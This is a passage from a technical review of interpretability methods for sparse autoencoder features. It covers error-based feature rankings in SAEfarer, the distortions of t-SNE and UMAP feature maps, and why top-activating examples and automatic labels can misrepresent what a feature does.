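The ranking starts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many items of each true class the model assigned to each class. SAEfarer makes a separate one for every feature, using only the articles that activate it. An article counts if the feature is active on at least one of its tokens. Here is an invented matrix for a feature that is active on 200 news articles:

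| True class | Predicted World | Predicted Sports | Predicted Business | Predicted Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sports | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Business | 2 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Sci/Tech | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

The user picks a predicted class and a true class. With Business as the prediction and Sci/Tech as the truth, this feature scores 30/200, or 15%, and SAEfarer compares that with the same percentage for every other feature. The wildcard "Any" stands for every class, so Business with Any gives the share of articles that the model classified as Business, rightly or wrongly, which is 122/200, or 61%. The wildcard "Different" stands for every class except the other one selected, so Business with Different gives the share wrongly classified as Business, which is 32/200, or 16%. Any with Different gives the overall error rate, 44/200, or 22%.

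Each row of the resulting table shows the feature's error rate, the share of articles that activate it, a small histogram of activation strength, the model's probabilities for the top classes, and the strongest example. A button in the row opens the feature's full page. The features have no labels, so the user judges the scent from the charts and that one example.

The full page adds a plot of the model's predictions at each level of activation. This supplies information missing from the ranking, because the confusion matrix counts a weak activation the same as a strong one. Kerrigan and colleagues show a Space Shuttle feature that also responds weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space, and the matrix counts that story along with the rocket launches. They suggest adding rankings that give more weight to strong activations.

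### Thirty minutes with five users

The five doctoral students who tried SAEfarer worked on interpretability or explainability and already knew about SAEs. Each session was a two-hour video call. After a tutorial, the students practised on a different model and answered questions to check that they could read the charts. They then had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier freely. The researchers suggested a few questions, such as which features were associated with mistakes and whether any features were surprising, and interviewed the students afterwards.

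The students found the rankings helpful, but did not find it obvious how to rank by error rate, or that reversing the order would show the features on which the model did best. They gave the tool 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The average of 79 corresponds to "Good".

The users' requests are more informative than the scores. Some users ranked features by error rate, opened one near the top, and thought the model's confusion looked reasonable. They could not tell from a snippet whether the model or the article's label was wrong, which was another reason to want the whole article. Being unable to check this is a serious gap in a tool for studying errors, because ranking by error rate also brings up features associated with bad labels in the dataset.

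Most of them also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, and one wanted the tool to find groups of features associated with particular errors. Three of the five asked to search for features by the tokens that activate them. In van Ham and Perer's terms, they had the ranking and wanted search and context.

The study had no comparison tool, and nobody scored the students' conclusions. It is evidence that informed users can operate SAEfarer and like it, but 30 minutes of free exploration isn't enough to establish whether the rankings led them to the right features.

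### What a sort order puts at the top

Ranking by a percentage has the well-known flaw that rare features crowd the top and bottom of the list, because small samples produce more extreme percentages. Suppose one feature is active on 5 articles, of which the model gets 4 wrong, and another is active on 500, of which it gets 300 wrong. The first ranks higher, with an error rate of 80% compared to 60%, but if the model had gotten one more of those 5 articles right, the two would be tied. With thousands of features to rank, some will land at the top or bottom by luck alone.

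A common remedy is to rank by the lower end of a confidence interval, which asks how low the true rate could plausibly be. For an observed rate *p* on *n* articles, the Wilson interval puts the lower end at:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 4 out of 5 this gives 37.6%, and for 300 out of 500 it gives 55.6%, so the order reverses. The table adds two more invented features, and assumes that the model gets 10% of all articles wrong:

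| Active on | Errors | Error rate | Lower bound | Errors beyond the usual 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 37.6% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 56.6% | 4.5 |
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 55.6% | 250 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 9.4% | 0 |

The bound still ranks a rare feature, with 5 errors out of 5, narrowly first. That may be what a researcher wants when looking for a rare but dangerous failure. Someone trying to improve the model overall would care more about how many mistakes a feature accounts for, and should sort by the last column, where the 500-article feature ranks first by a wide margin. Sorting by the raw number of errors would be a mistake, because the feature in the bottom row has the most errors but has nothing to do with them.

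SAEfarer shows the activation rate next to the error rate, so a careful user can spot a feature that activates on very few articles. An alternative is to filter out features below some minimum. This is easy to understand, but the user never sees the features it removes, whereas the bound only moves doubtful features down the ranking.

Other scores have different biases, such as favoring common features over rare ones. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes ranking image features by their average strength over the 50 image patches that activate them most, and keeping the top 100. Under this ranking, a feature that responds at strength 10 to ten patches, and not at all to any others, averages only 2. For the next stage, which tested whether the features mattered to the model's predictions, the researchers dropped the ranking and picked eight by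 eye, choosing readable features that covered different parts of an aircraft. This is a sensible way to get variety, but the results may not hold for less readable features.

### What label search cannot reach

A search over labels can only find what the labeller named. SAEfarer's nuclear weapons feature is also active, more weakly, on stories about troops in Afghanistan. A labeller who saw only the strongest examples would have no reason to mention troops, and anyone who searched for "troops" would miss the feature. So when a search returns nothing, the dictionary may have no such feature, or it may have one under another name.

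The search by token that the students requested doesn't depend on feature labels. The browser runs a piece of text through the model and lists the features that are active on it. This list can be so long that the user again needs a ranking. In the news model, eight features are active on each token, so a 40-token snippet could bring up as many as 320.

It therefore makes sense to check what a search or ranking leaves out by occasionally opening some of the remaining features at random. Even if thirty in a row are irrelevant, that result is statistically compatible with up to about 10% of the remainder being relevant, or nearly 100,000 features in a dictionary of a million.

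## Two-dimensional maps of features

Opening features at random is slow, and many researchers would rather see the whole dictionary at once. A feature map shows each feature as a dot and is meant to place related features near one another. It is a projection of high-dimensional data onto two dimensions, so it discards nearly everything about the data, and the common methods differ in what they keep.

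### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the three. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and uses these two as the axes of a plot. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that the earliest such plot they could find dates from 1960 and shows 48 turtle shells. A PCA plot is a projection, like a shadow, so two points that are far apart in it are at least that far apart in the data, but two that touch may be far apart along a direction the plot leaves out.

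t-SNE, which dates from 2008, moves the dots around until each has roughly the right neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the mathematics. For a point *i*, the program first gives every other point *j* a probability of being its neighbour:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2*σ*ᵢ²) / (sum over all *k* ≠ *i* of exp(−*d*ᵢₖ²/2*σ*ᵢ²))

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points in the original space, and *σ*ᵢ controls how far the neighbourhood of *i* reaches. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts *σ*ᵢ separately for each point to match it. With *n* points in all, it then combines the two directions into one number per pair:

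*P*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

For two dots at a distance *r*ᵢⱼ in the picture, the matching number is:

*Q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *r*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / (sum of (1 + *r*²)⁻¹ over all pairs)

Both sets of numbers add up to 1. The program moves the dots to make *Q* resemble *P*, which it does by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

KL = sum over all pairs of *P*ᵢⱼ log(*P*ᵢⱼ/*Q*ᵢⱼ)

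This sum penalises separating two neighbours more heavily than placing two unrelated points together. If a pair has a *P* of 0.01 and a *Q* of 0.001, the picture has separated two neighbours, and the pair adds 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, to the total. If the values are swapped, the picture has placed two unrelated points together, and the pair's own term is −0.0023. This second mistake is penalised only indirectly, because the *Q*s add up to 1 and a false neighbour leaves less for the true ones. t-SNE therefore prioritises keeping neighbours together.

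UMAP, from 2018, also works from neighbours. It links each point to its nearest ones (15 by default), weights the links, and arranges the dots so that the links in the picture match those in the data. It measures the mismatch with a different formula, a cross-entropy.

### What happens to distance, size and density

The weight exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²) falls from 0.011 at a distance of 3*σ* to about 0.000000015 at 6*σ*, and is far smaller still at 12*σ*. Clusters at 6*σ* and 12*σ* therefore both contribute practically nothing to *P*, so almost nothing makes the program draw the second one further away.

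The map doesn't preserve the size or density of clusters because *σ* adapts to how spread out the points are. If two well-separated clusters have the same number of points but one is twice as spread out, the program doubles *σ* for the looser cluster, gets the same probabilities, and draws both clusters the same size.

The same formula also discards the ratios between distances. Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−*C*/2*σ*²), which cancels. t-SNE therefore treats squared distances of 1 and 4 the same as squared distances of 101 and 104, although one neighbour is twice as far away as the other in the first case and the distances are almost equal (10.05 and 10.20) in the second.

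Bergam and colleagues used this to prove that any t-SNE picture of well-separated clusters could also have come from data with almost no separation. As an example, they started from measurements of 2,638 cells and made an "impostor" dataset in which all the distances were nearly equal. t-SNE drew essentially the same clusters for both. Earlier proofs had established that strongly clustered data produce a clustered picture, but we can't safely infer from a clustered picture that the data are strongly clustered.

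The impostor dataset kept the order of the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours as before. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful. Random noise in many dimensions adds about the same amount to each squared distance, so a method that ignores this addition can find groups despite the noise.

t-SNE also tends to hide outliers. The probabilities *p*(*j*|*i*) add up to 1 for every point, however remote, so t-SNE has to place even a very distant point near other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a t-SNE plot of a large dataset, the gap between one point and all the rest can't be much more than three times the width of the rest, whatever the data look like. In practice, they seldom saw a gap of more than a fifth of that width. When they plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudsters, PCA kept most of the fraudsters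 apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else.

The proofs cover only t-SNE. UMAP is not exactly invariant to an added constant, but in Bergam and colleagues' tests it also produced similar clusters for the real cells and the impostor dataset.

### How researchers use the maps

Specialists have warned about most of this for years. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, checked whether anyone had listened, by reviewing 136 visual analytics papers. They sorted the uses of projections into seven tasks:

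| Task | Better suited, according to Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Finding a point's neighbours | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Judging the distance between points | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how well labelled classes separate | PCA, MDS |
| Judging the distance between clusters | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing the density of clusters | PCA, MDS |

(MDS, or multidimensional scaling, arranges the dots so that distances in the picture match the original distances as closely as possible.)

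t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Papers that used a projection to find things had mostly chosen a suitable method, but papers that used one to judge distance, separation or density often had not. More than 40% gave no reason for their choice. The pattern was similar among papers published after two influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out in 2016 and 2019.

These counts come from a coarse rule. Hardly any of the papers reported their settings, so Jeon and colleagues judged each one only by its choice of method. By that rule, about half the uses of PCA and MDS were also misuses. Some of those plots may have served their purpose.

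In interviews, eight of 12 researchers who regularly used projections had tuned the settings by hand to get a picture that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to anything else. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Changing the settings until clusters appear also amounts to making many comparisons and reporting only one.

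The researchers also interviewed eight specialists in these methods. Five blamed the well-maintained software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes alternatives look like hard work, and two suspected that people are drawn to pictures with clear clusters. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that misinterpretation was common in those fields as well as in visual analytics.

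The table conflicts with Bergam and colleagues on outliers. Jeon and colleagues rely on an earlier user study in which people found outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, whereas Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE the wrong tool for finding them. The two groups may mean different kinds of outliers. A point just outside a cluster can be easy to see on a t-SNE plot, but t-SNE pulls a point that is far from everything closer to the rest. The second kind matters more for feature maps because ranked lists tend to miss rare features with no close relatives.

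### Running the program again

t-SNE and UMAP involve some randomness, so a second run on the same data can give a different picture. It seems reasonable to run the program several times and trust whatever stays the same. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, tested this on 31 datasets, with UMAP at its default settings. They made 1,000 pictures of each dataset, or fewer for the largest ones. To compare two pictures, they shifted, rotated and rescaled one to fit the other as well as possible, and measured how far apart the matching dots still were.

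Stability varied widely between datasets. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts using the same data and settings could have counted different numbers of clusters, a problem that repeated runs are meant to reveal.

The other, worse problem is that UMAP can show the same false structure on every run. Nylund and colleagues also mapped random points from a three-dimensional bell curve, which contains no clusters. UMAP drew patches of higher and lower density in almost the same places every time, and the median of 1,000 runs looked nearly identical to a single run. Every run used the same random sample, with the same accidental clumps, so agreement between runs shows only that the program is consistent.

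Their remedy is to change the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points, and then take each dot's median position across the runs. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the spurious patches without much effect on standard measures of picture quality. More noise tended to improve the large-scale arrangement but preserve local neighbours less well. They also suggest five ways to display the variation, such as drawing an ellipse around each dot to show the range of its positions, but they did not test whether any of these help people draw better conclusions.

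A stronger test of a feature map would be to retrain the SAE from a different random initialization and map the new dictionary. A group that appears in only one of the two dictionaries is unlikely to be a fact about the model.

### The dispute in genomics

Single-cell genomics measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, and its researchers use these maps constantly. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that they should stop relying on them. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data with its 30 nearest on the map, and the average overlap was equivalent to no more than about 14 of the 30. They calculated that to keep all distances among 10,000 cells within 20% of their true values, a projection would need at least 1,842 dimensions. (That is a worst case, and a particular dataset may need fewer.)

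Their most practical example concerns merging data from two laboratories. Two merging methods mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but only one result looked well mixed in the UMAP plots. A reader would have preferred that method because of how UMAP drew the data.

Chari and Pachter also wrote a program, Picasso, that arranges cells in any shape the user chooses, including an elephant. By their two measures, the elephant-shaped map represented the data about as well as t-SNE or UMAP. They conclude that such maps are "counter-productive" for exploration.

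Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant comparison and got the same scores. They object that both measures concern distances and spread, which t-SNE and UMAP were never designed to keep. They therefore looked at each cell's neighbours on the map:

| | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cells whose type the map neighbours predict correctly | Over 90% | Under 62% |
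| Map neighbours that are also true nearest neighbours | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

The cell types in the first row came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues repeated the analysis on simulated cells with known types and got the same result.

Both sides found that most of a cell's neighbours on the map are not its nearest neighbours in the data, and both advise against measuring anything on the map. They disagree about whether the map is good enough if those neighbours are at least the same type of cell. It usually is for a biologist who wants to see what kinds of cell are in a sample, and the elephant example is a poor argument against that use. But Lause and colleagues replied only to that example, so the merging example still stands.

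In their review, De Bodt and colleagues also defend the maps as a way to form hypotheses. The 21 authors are not neutral, since they include Leland McInnes, who led the work on UMAP, and Kobak. Still, they give good examples of what researchers have noticed on a map, including duplicate samples, wrong labels and a cluster of retracted papers. Researchers could check each of these against the data.

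### Why feature directions are hard to map

A feature map usually shows the features' directions, so the distances between features come from the angles between their directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are almost perpendicular.

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of an activation in Gemma-2 2B, is typically about 0.02 above or below zero. If we rotate the space so that the first direction points along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's 2,304 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/2,304. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is 0, and its typical size is √(1/2,304), or 1/48.

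For directions of length 1, distance depends on the cosine alone:

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine

Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0 are 1.414 apart. A cosine three times the typical size gives a distance of 1.37 if it is positive and 1.46 if it is negative, so nearly every pair is within about 3% of 1.414. A dictionary may have 65,000 features, but at most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another.

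Among 65,000 random directions, the closest to a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it, which makes it 5% nearer than the average. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE would still give every direction about 30 neighbours, because it discards whatever is common to all the distances and uses only the small differences that remain. This is valuable if the differences are real, but t-SNE magnifies accidental differences just as much.

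Bergam and colleagues tested an extreme case of 200 points that were all the same distance apart. By changing the squared distances by no more than 1%, they could make t-SNE produce strikingly different pictures, and UMAP was unstable too. They chose the changes deliberately, so this wouldn't happen to an ordinary dictionary by accident, but it shows that the distances barely constrain such a picture.

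PCA does no better here, even though Jeon and colleagues recommend it for judging distances. Two of 2,304 axes would capture roughly 0.1% of the variation among random directions. Chari and Pachter point out that PCA of equidistant points amounts to a random projection that produces "mirages" of structure and outliers.

The directions of trained features are not random. *Llama Scope* (2024) examined 36 features with similar directions, from SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that all of them concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters and other threats to humanity. It reports that features with high cosine similarity tend to have similar meanings, although cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity of meaning. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found larger groupings. Features that are active together lie near one another much more than chance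 would predict, and mathematics and code features form a "lobe" of their own.

Some features may sit close together on a map because of how the SAE was trained. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points around a circle. The SAEs used 4, 8 or 24 features, each covering an arc, because this gave a slightly lower training loss than using two features for the two dimensions. If a large SAE does the same with something continuous, such as dates, its map might have a dense clump of features that belong to one concept. Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real SAEs do this on a large scale.

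### An atlas with a blank map

Maps vary in how much of this closeness they preserve. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) used UMAP to map features from an image model. The map showed structure among the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families of features were fuzzy. A different kind of dictionary, designed to study symmetry, gave much clearer groups. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two maps used different measures of distance.

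*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies two models trained on single-cell data. For one of them, Geneformer, it uses a separate SAE for each of 18 layers, each with 4,608 features in 1,152 dimensions. Every UMAP of the feature directions was a structureless cloud.

Kendiukhov attributes this to the features being nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0007. That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because positive and negative cosines cancel out and even several thousand very close pairs among more than 10 million would hardly change it. The average absolute cosine is between 0.033 and 0.040, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.024 for random directions, so the features are somewhat more aligned than chance. But this alignment has little to do with which features are active together. Kendiukhov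 grouped the features into modules by joint activity, and two features in the same module had a cosine only 0.075 standard deviations higher than two from different modules.

That is hard to reconcile with the lobes Li and colleagues reported. The models are very different, though, since one was trained on text and the other on genes. An effect can also be tiny for any one pair and still be far beyond chance over a whole dictionary. A UMAP picture depends on each point's few nearest neighbours, so it might not reveal such an effect.

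Kendiukhov drew the network of joint activity instead. For each pair of features, the study calculates the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log₂(share of positions where both are active / (share for the first × share for the second))

In these SAEs, 32 of the 4,608 features are active at each position, so an average feature is active at 0.69% of positions. Two unrelated features with that average rate would both be active at about 0.0048% of positions, or roughly 195 of the 4 million in the sample. If the observed count is four times that, the PMI is 2. The study kept the links that were too strong to be chance and used a standard algorithm to divide the network into modules, which gave 6 to 12 per layer. It then drew the network with a force-directed layout, in which linked dots attract each other and all dots repel each other.

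Each module forms a coherent region in these drawings, but the algorithm that found the modules and the layout that drew them used the same links, so the regions aren't separate evidence that the modules are real. Chari and Pachter criticise cell maps for the same reason, since the clustering program and UMAP often start from the same list of neighbours. Biological knowledge from outside the network gives better evidence. The first layer's modules match recognisable biology, such as the cell cycle and immune signalling, and Kendiukhov also found the module structure in projections based on the features' biological annotations.

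The drawing also answers a different question from the UMAP, because it shows joint activity and not similarity of direction.

### A graph in place of a map

SAE Semantic Explorer, the browser that starts from a set of words, keeps the directions but replaces the map with a graph. The paper that introduced it, *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, uses 65,000 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B. The tool builds the graph as follows:

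1. The user loads a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories. The tool retrieves the features whose automatic labels have a similar meaning to one of the concepts.
2. The tool calculates the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, between every pair of retrieved features. It looks for the point where the distribution of distances bends sharply and uses this as a radius.
3. It picks a feature as a centre and puts every feature within the radius into a "ball". It adds more balls until every feature is in at least one.
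4. Each ball becomes a node in the graph. Two nodes get a link if their balls have a feature in common.
5. If a node has more than five features, the tool shrinks the radius by 10% at a time until none does.

Suppose the ball mapper algorithm runs with a radius of 1.5 on features on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3.5 and 8. A ball centred on 0 contains 0 and 1. The next centre is 2, whose ball contains 1, 2 and 3.5. The last ball contains only 8. Each ball becomes a node in the graph. The first two nodes are linked because both balls contain the feature at 1, and the third has no links.

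Links in this graph have a definite meaning, unlike gaps on a UMAP plot. An isolated feature also stays isolated, whereas t-SNE would place it near others. But the graph depends on the radius. If the features were random directions in 2,304 dimensions, nearly all cosine distances would be between 0.94 and 1.06. A radius of 0.8 would then put every feature in its own ball, and a radius of 1 would put about half of the features in each ball. The method works only if some features are much closer together than random directions are.

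In one of the paper's examples, three features about music albums share a node. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours in the full space, but UMAP had placed them apart. In another, a node with features for sugar, honey and bees connects food with animals. In a third, a chain of linked nodes leads from mathematics to computer science. Chains like this need to be read with some care, because the two ends can have nothing in common even when every step is short.

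In the UMAP view, features for everyday things form a dense group in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers, and a more integrated structure in the later ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the model forms broad representations, specialises them and then combines them. This interpretation relies on comparing distances between clusters across separate UMAP plots, which is one of the least reliable uses of UMAP. The ball mapper view instead showed a larger number of small clusters in the middle layers. Measuring the cosines within and between categories at each layer would test the paper's interpretation directly.

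These examples come from the tool's developers, who ran no user study. The examples show that the graph can correct a UMAP plot in particular cases, but not that researchers reach better conclusions with it. The developers acknowledge that the graph also has the usual limits of a label search.

### Questions for a feature map

A t-SNE or UMAP map of feature directions is more useful for some questions than for others, and most of them have a more direct answer elsewhere:

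| Question | What the map offers | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are most like this one? | Some candidates, with many missing | A list ranked by cosine similarity |
| Does the dictionary contain groups? | Suggestions | Clustering in the full space |
| Are these two groups closely related? | Almost nothing | Cosines between the groups |
| Is this group more varied than that one? | Almost nothing | Cosines within each group |
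| Is this feature unlike all the others? | Little, and it may mislead | The cosine of its nearest neighbour |
| Are these features active together? | Almost nothing | Counts of joint activity |

Clustering in the full space is practical even for a large dictionary. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts all of an SAE's directions into 512 or 768 groups this way. A feature browser could do the same and colour the dots by group, so that a group scattered across the screen would show that the layout had distorted distances. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package for biologists that marks where a map has such distortions.

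Comparing two maps is riskier than reading one because similar datasets can easily look different, as the merging example from genomics shows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, uses UMAP to compare feature directions before and after a change in the training data, and sensibly treats the maps as exploratory.

People may also see groups without knowing how to interpret them. In the user study in *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies*, biologists familiar with single-cell maps used a view of group sizes to quickly find differences between datasets. Machine-learning researchers had more trouble with the same view. One of them said, "Groups do jump out; I'm just not sure how to interpret it."

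A feature map may be most useful for keeping track of a search. If the browser marks every feature the user has opened, large unmarked areas remind the user that the search terms have missed something, and a few random features from each area will give some idea of what. This only requires the map to put features near others of roughly the same kind, which is the one thing that both sides in the genomics dispute have some evidence for.

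## Judging a feature from its examples and its label

After finding a feature through a map or a search, the researcher has to work out what it responds to. Most people read the top-activating examples and the automatic label, and stop if the two match. But the label usually comes from those same few examples, so the two can match and still misrepresent most of what the feature does.

### What the strongest examples leave out

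Take an invented feature whose top 20 examples are all about sailing, and whose label is "sailing". A researcher with plenty of time checks a large collection of snippets and gets these counts:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| About sailing | 600 | 1,400 |
| About something else | 900 | All the rest |

The label fits all of the top 20 examples but only 600 of the 1,500 activations (40%). The feature is active on 600 of the 2,000 snippets about sailing (30%).

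If the 20 examples were a random draw from the 1,500, all of them would be about sailing only about once in 110 million draws, so the researcher would have good reason to trust the label. But the browser chose them for their strength. They are the top 1.3% of activations, and they are a guide to the rest only if the feature responds to the same thing at every strength. SAEfarer's nuclear weapons feature didn't. The sailing feature might look like this:

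| Activations | Average strength | About sailing |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 300 | 10 | 95% |
| Next 300 | 5 | 60% |
| Next 300 | 3 | 28% |
| Next 300 | 2 | 12% |
| Weakest 300 | 1 | 5% |

Top examples are useful evidence because strong activations contribute more to the SAE's reconstruction. Weighting each activation by its strength raises the label's coverage from 40% to 65%. The weighted figure is better for understanding what the feature mostly adds to the model's activations, while the unweighted one is better for an alarm that goes off whenever the feature is active.

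In the terms of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the 40% is the feature's specificity to sailing and the 30% is its sensitivity. (Statisticians would call the 40% "precision" and use "specificity" for something else.)

The label covers too little because it leaves out the 900 other activations. If they are about ferries and harbours, "boats" would be a better label. If they are about tax law, the feature is polysemantic (it responds to unrelated things), and no short label will fit.

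The 1,400 inactive sailing snippets are harder to interpret. The feature may respond only to sailing races, in which case the label is too broad and the researcher can narrow it. But if the inactive snippets look just like the active ones, the feature is missing cases, and rewording the label won't help. The researcher has to read the inactive snippets to find out, but an ordinary feature page doesn't show any.

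### One neuron, three meanings

The best-known case of top examples misleading researchers predates the SAEs in today's feature browsers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of Google's language model BERT. They ranked sentences by how strongly each activated a neuron and read the top ten.

In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about what songs meant. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who had looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the collection.

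To check that this was not due to chance, two annotators read each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set contained top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were present in the sentences, but they changed with the collection. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Random directions in the same space seemed just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

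Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each collection fills its own region of the space. Going far enough in any direction within a region leads to a cluster of similar sentences at its edge. The pattern therefore comes from the cluster, and the same direction leads to a different cluster in another collection. Annotators' eagerness to find patterns added to the problem. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another recorded 40 in only 25 sets.

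Some of the structure did hold up. For about 1.6% of the tested pairs of neurons and words, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. This is far more than chance would produce.

An SAE is supposed to separate the concepts that a neuron mixes, so its features should be less prone to this illusion. But a feature page still takes its examples from one body of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. It checked that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. A feature browser could let readers make a similar check by showing the source of each snippet.

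### Predicting what activates a unit

People can easily find a pattern in a unit's examples, but predicting what else will activate the unit is a harder test. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, an image model. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

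The study evaluated synthetic images, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and used ordinary photographs as a baseline. The ten participants were right more often with the photographs (92% of the time) than with the synthetic images (82%). With no examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

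These scores are close to the best people can do, because the researchers chose the new photographs from the two extremes of activation. Later experiments made the task harder in two ways.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph activates a unit. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, each with a square patch over a different area, and chose the copy that they thought would still activate it strongly. Among 323 crowd workers, those who had seen no examples were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they assumed that the main object mattered. Those who had seen examples of any kind were right about 67% of the time. So the examples helped people much less in finding the cause of the activation than in recognising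 another photograph of the same sort.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. In the easy version of the task, participants again did well with photographs, scoring about 80%, and units in newer and larger models were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet's.

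For two of the models, they then repeated the test with less extreme new photographs, but kept the strongest and weakest images as examples. At the first step down, the strong photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, which makes it less likely that the strongest photographs were a different kind of case.

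This is the best human evidence against relying on top examples, since participants who seemed to understand a unit had mostly learned about its extremes. The units that were easiest to predict at first did not reliably stay easy, so even a clear set of top examples did not guarantee that people understood a unit beyond its extremes. These units came from image models, and people may do better or worse with text.

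Later work also took up the poor showing of synthetic images. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that GoogLeNet processes synthetic images for its last layer along very different paths from natural ones, which may explain why they tell people less about natural photographs. For evaluating explanations in general, Barez and colleagues recommend a measure based on the same idea as these experiments:

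explanation utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

By this measure, the examples in the patch experiment were worth about 7 percentage points.

Human tests are too expensive for a whole dictionary. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that price, testing a dictionary of a million features would cost about $3.6 million. Researchers have therefore used language models to make the predictions instead.

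### How a language model writes and scores a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for automatic labelling. They gave GPT-4 the five excerpts on which a neuron responded most strongly and had it write a short explanation. A language model then received the explanation without the activations and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of some text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted activations *p* and the actual ones *a*:

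*r* = sum of (*a* − mean *a*)(*p* − mean *p*) / √(sum of (*a* − mean *a*)² × sum of (*p* − mean *p*)²)

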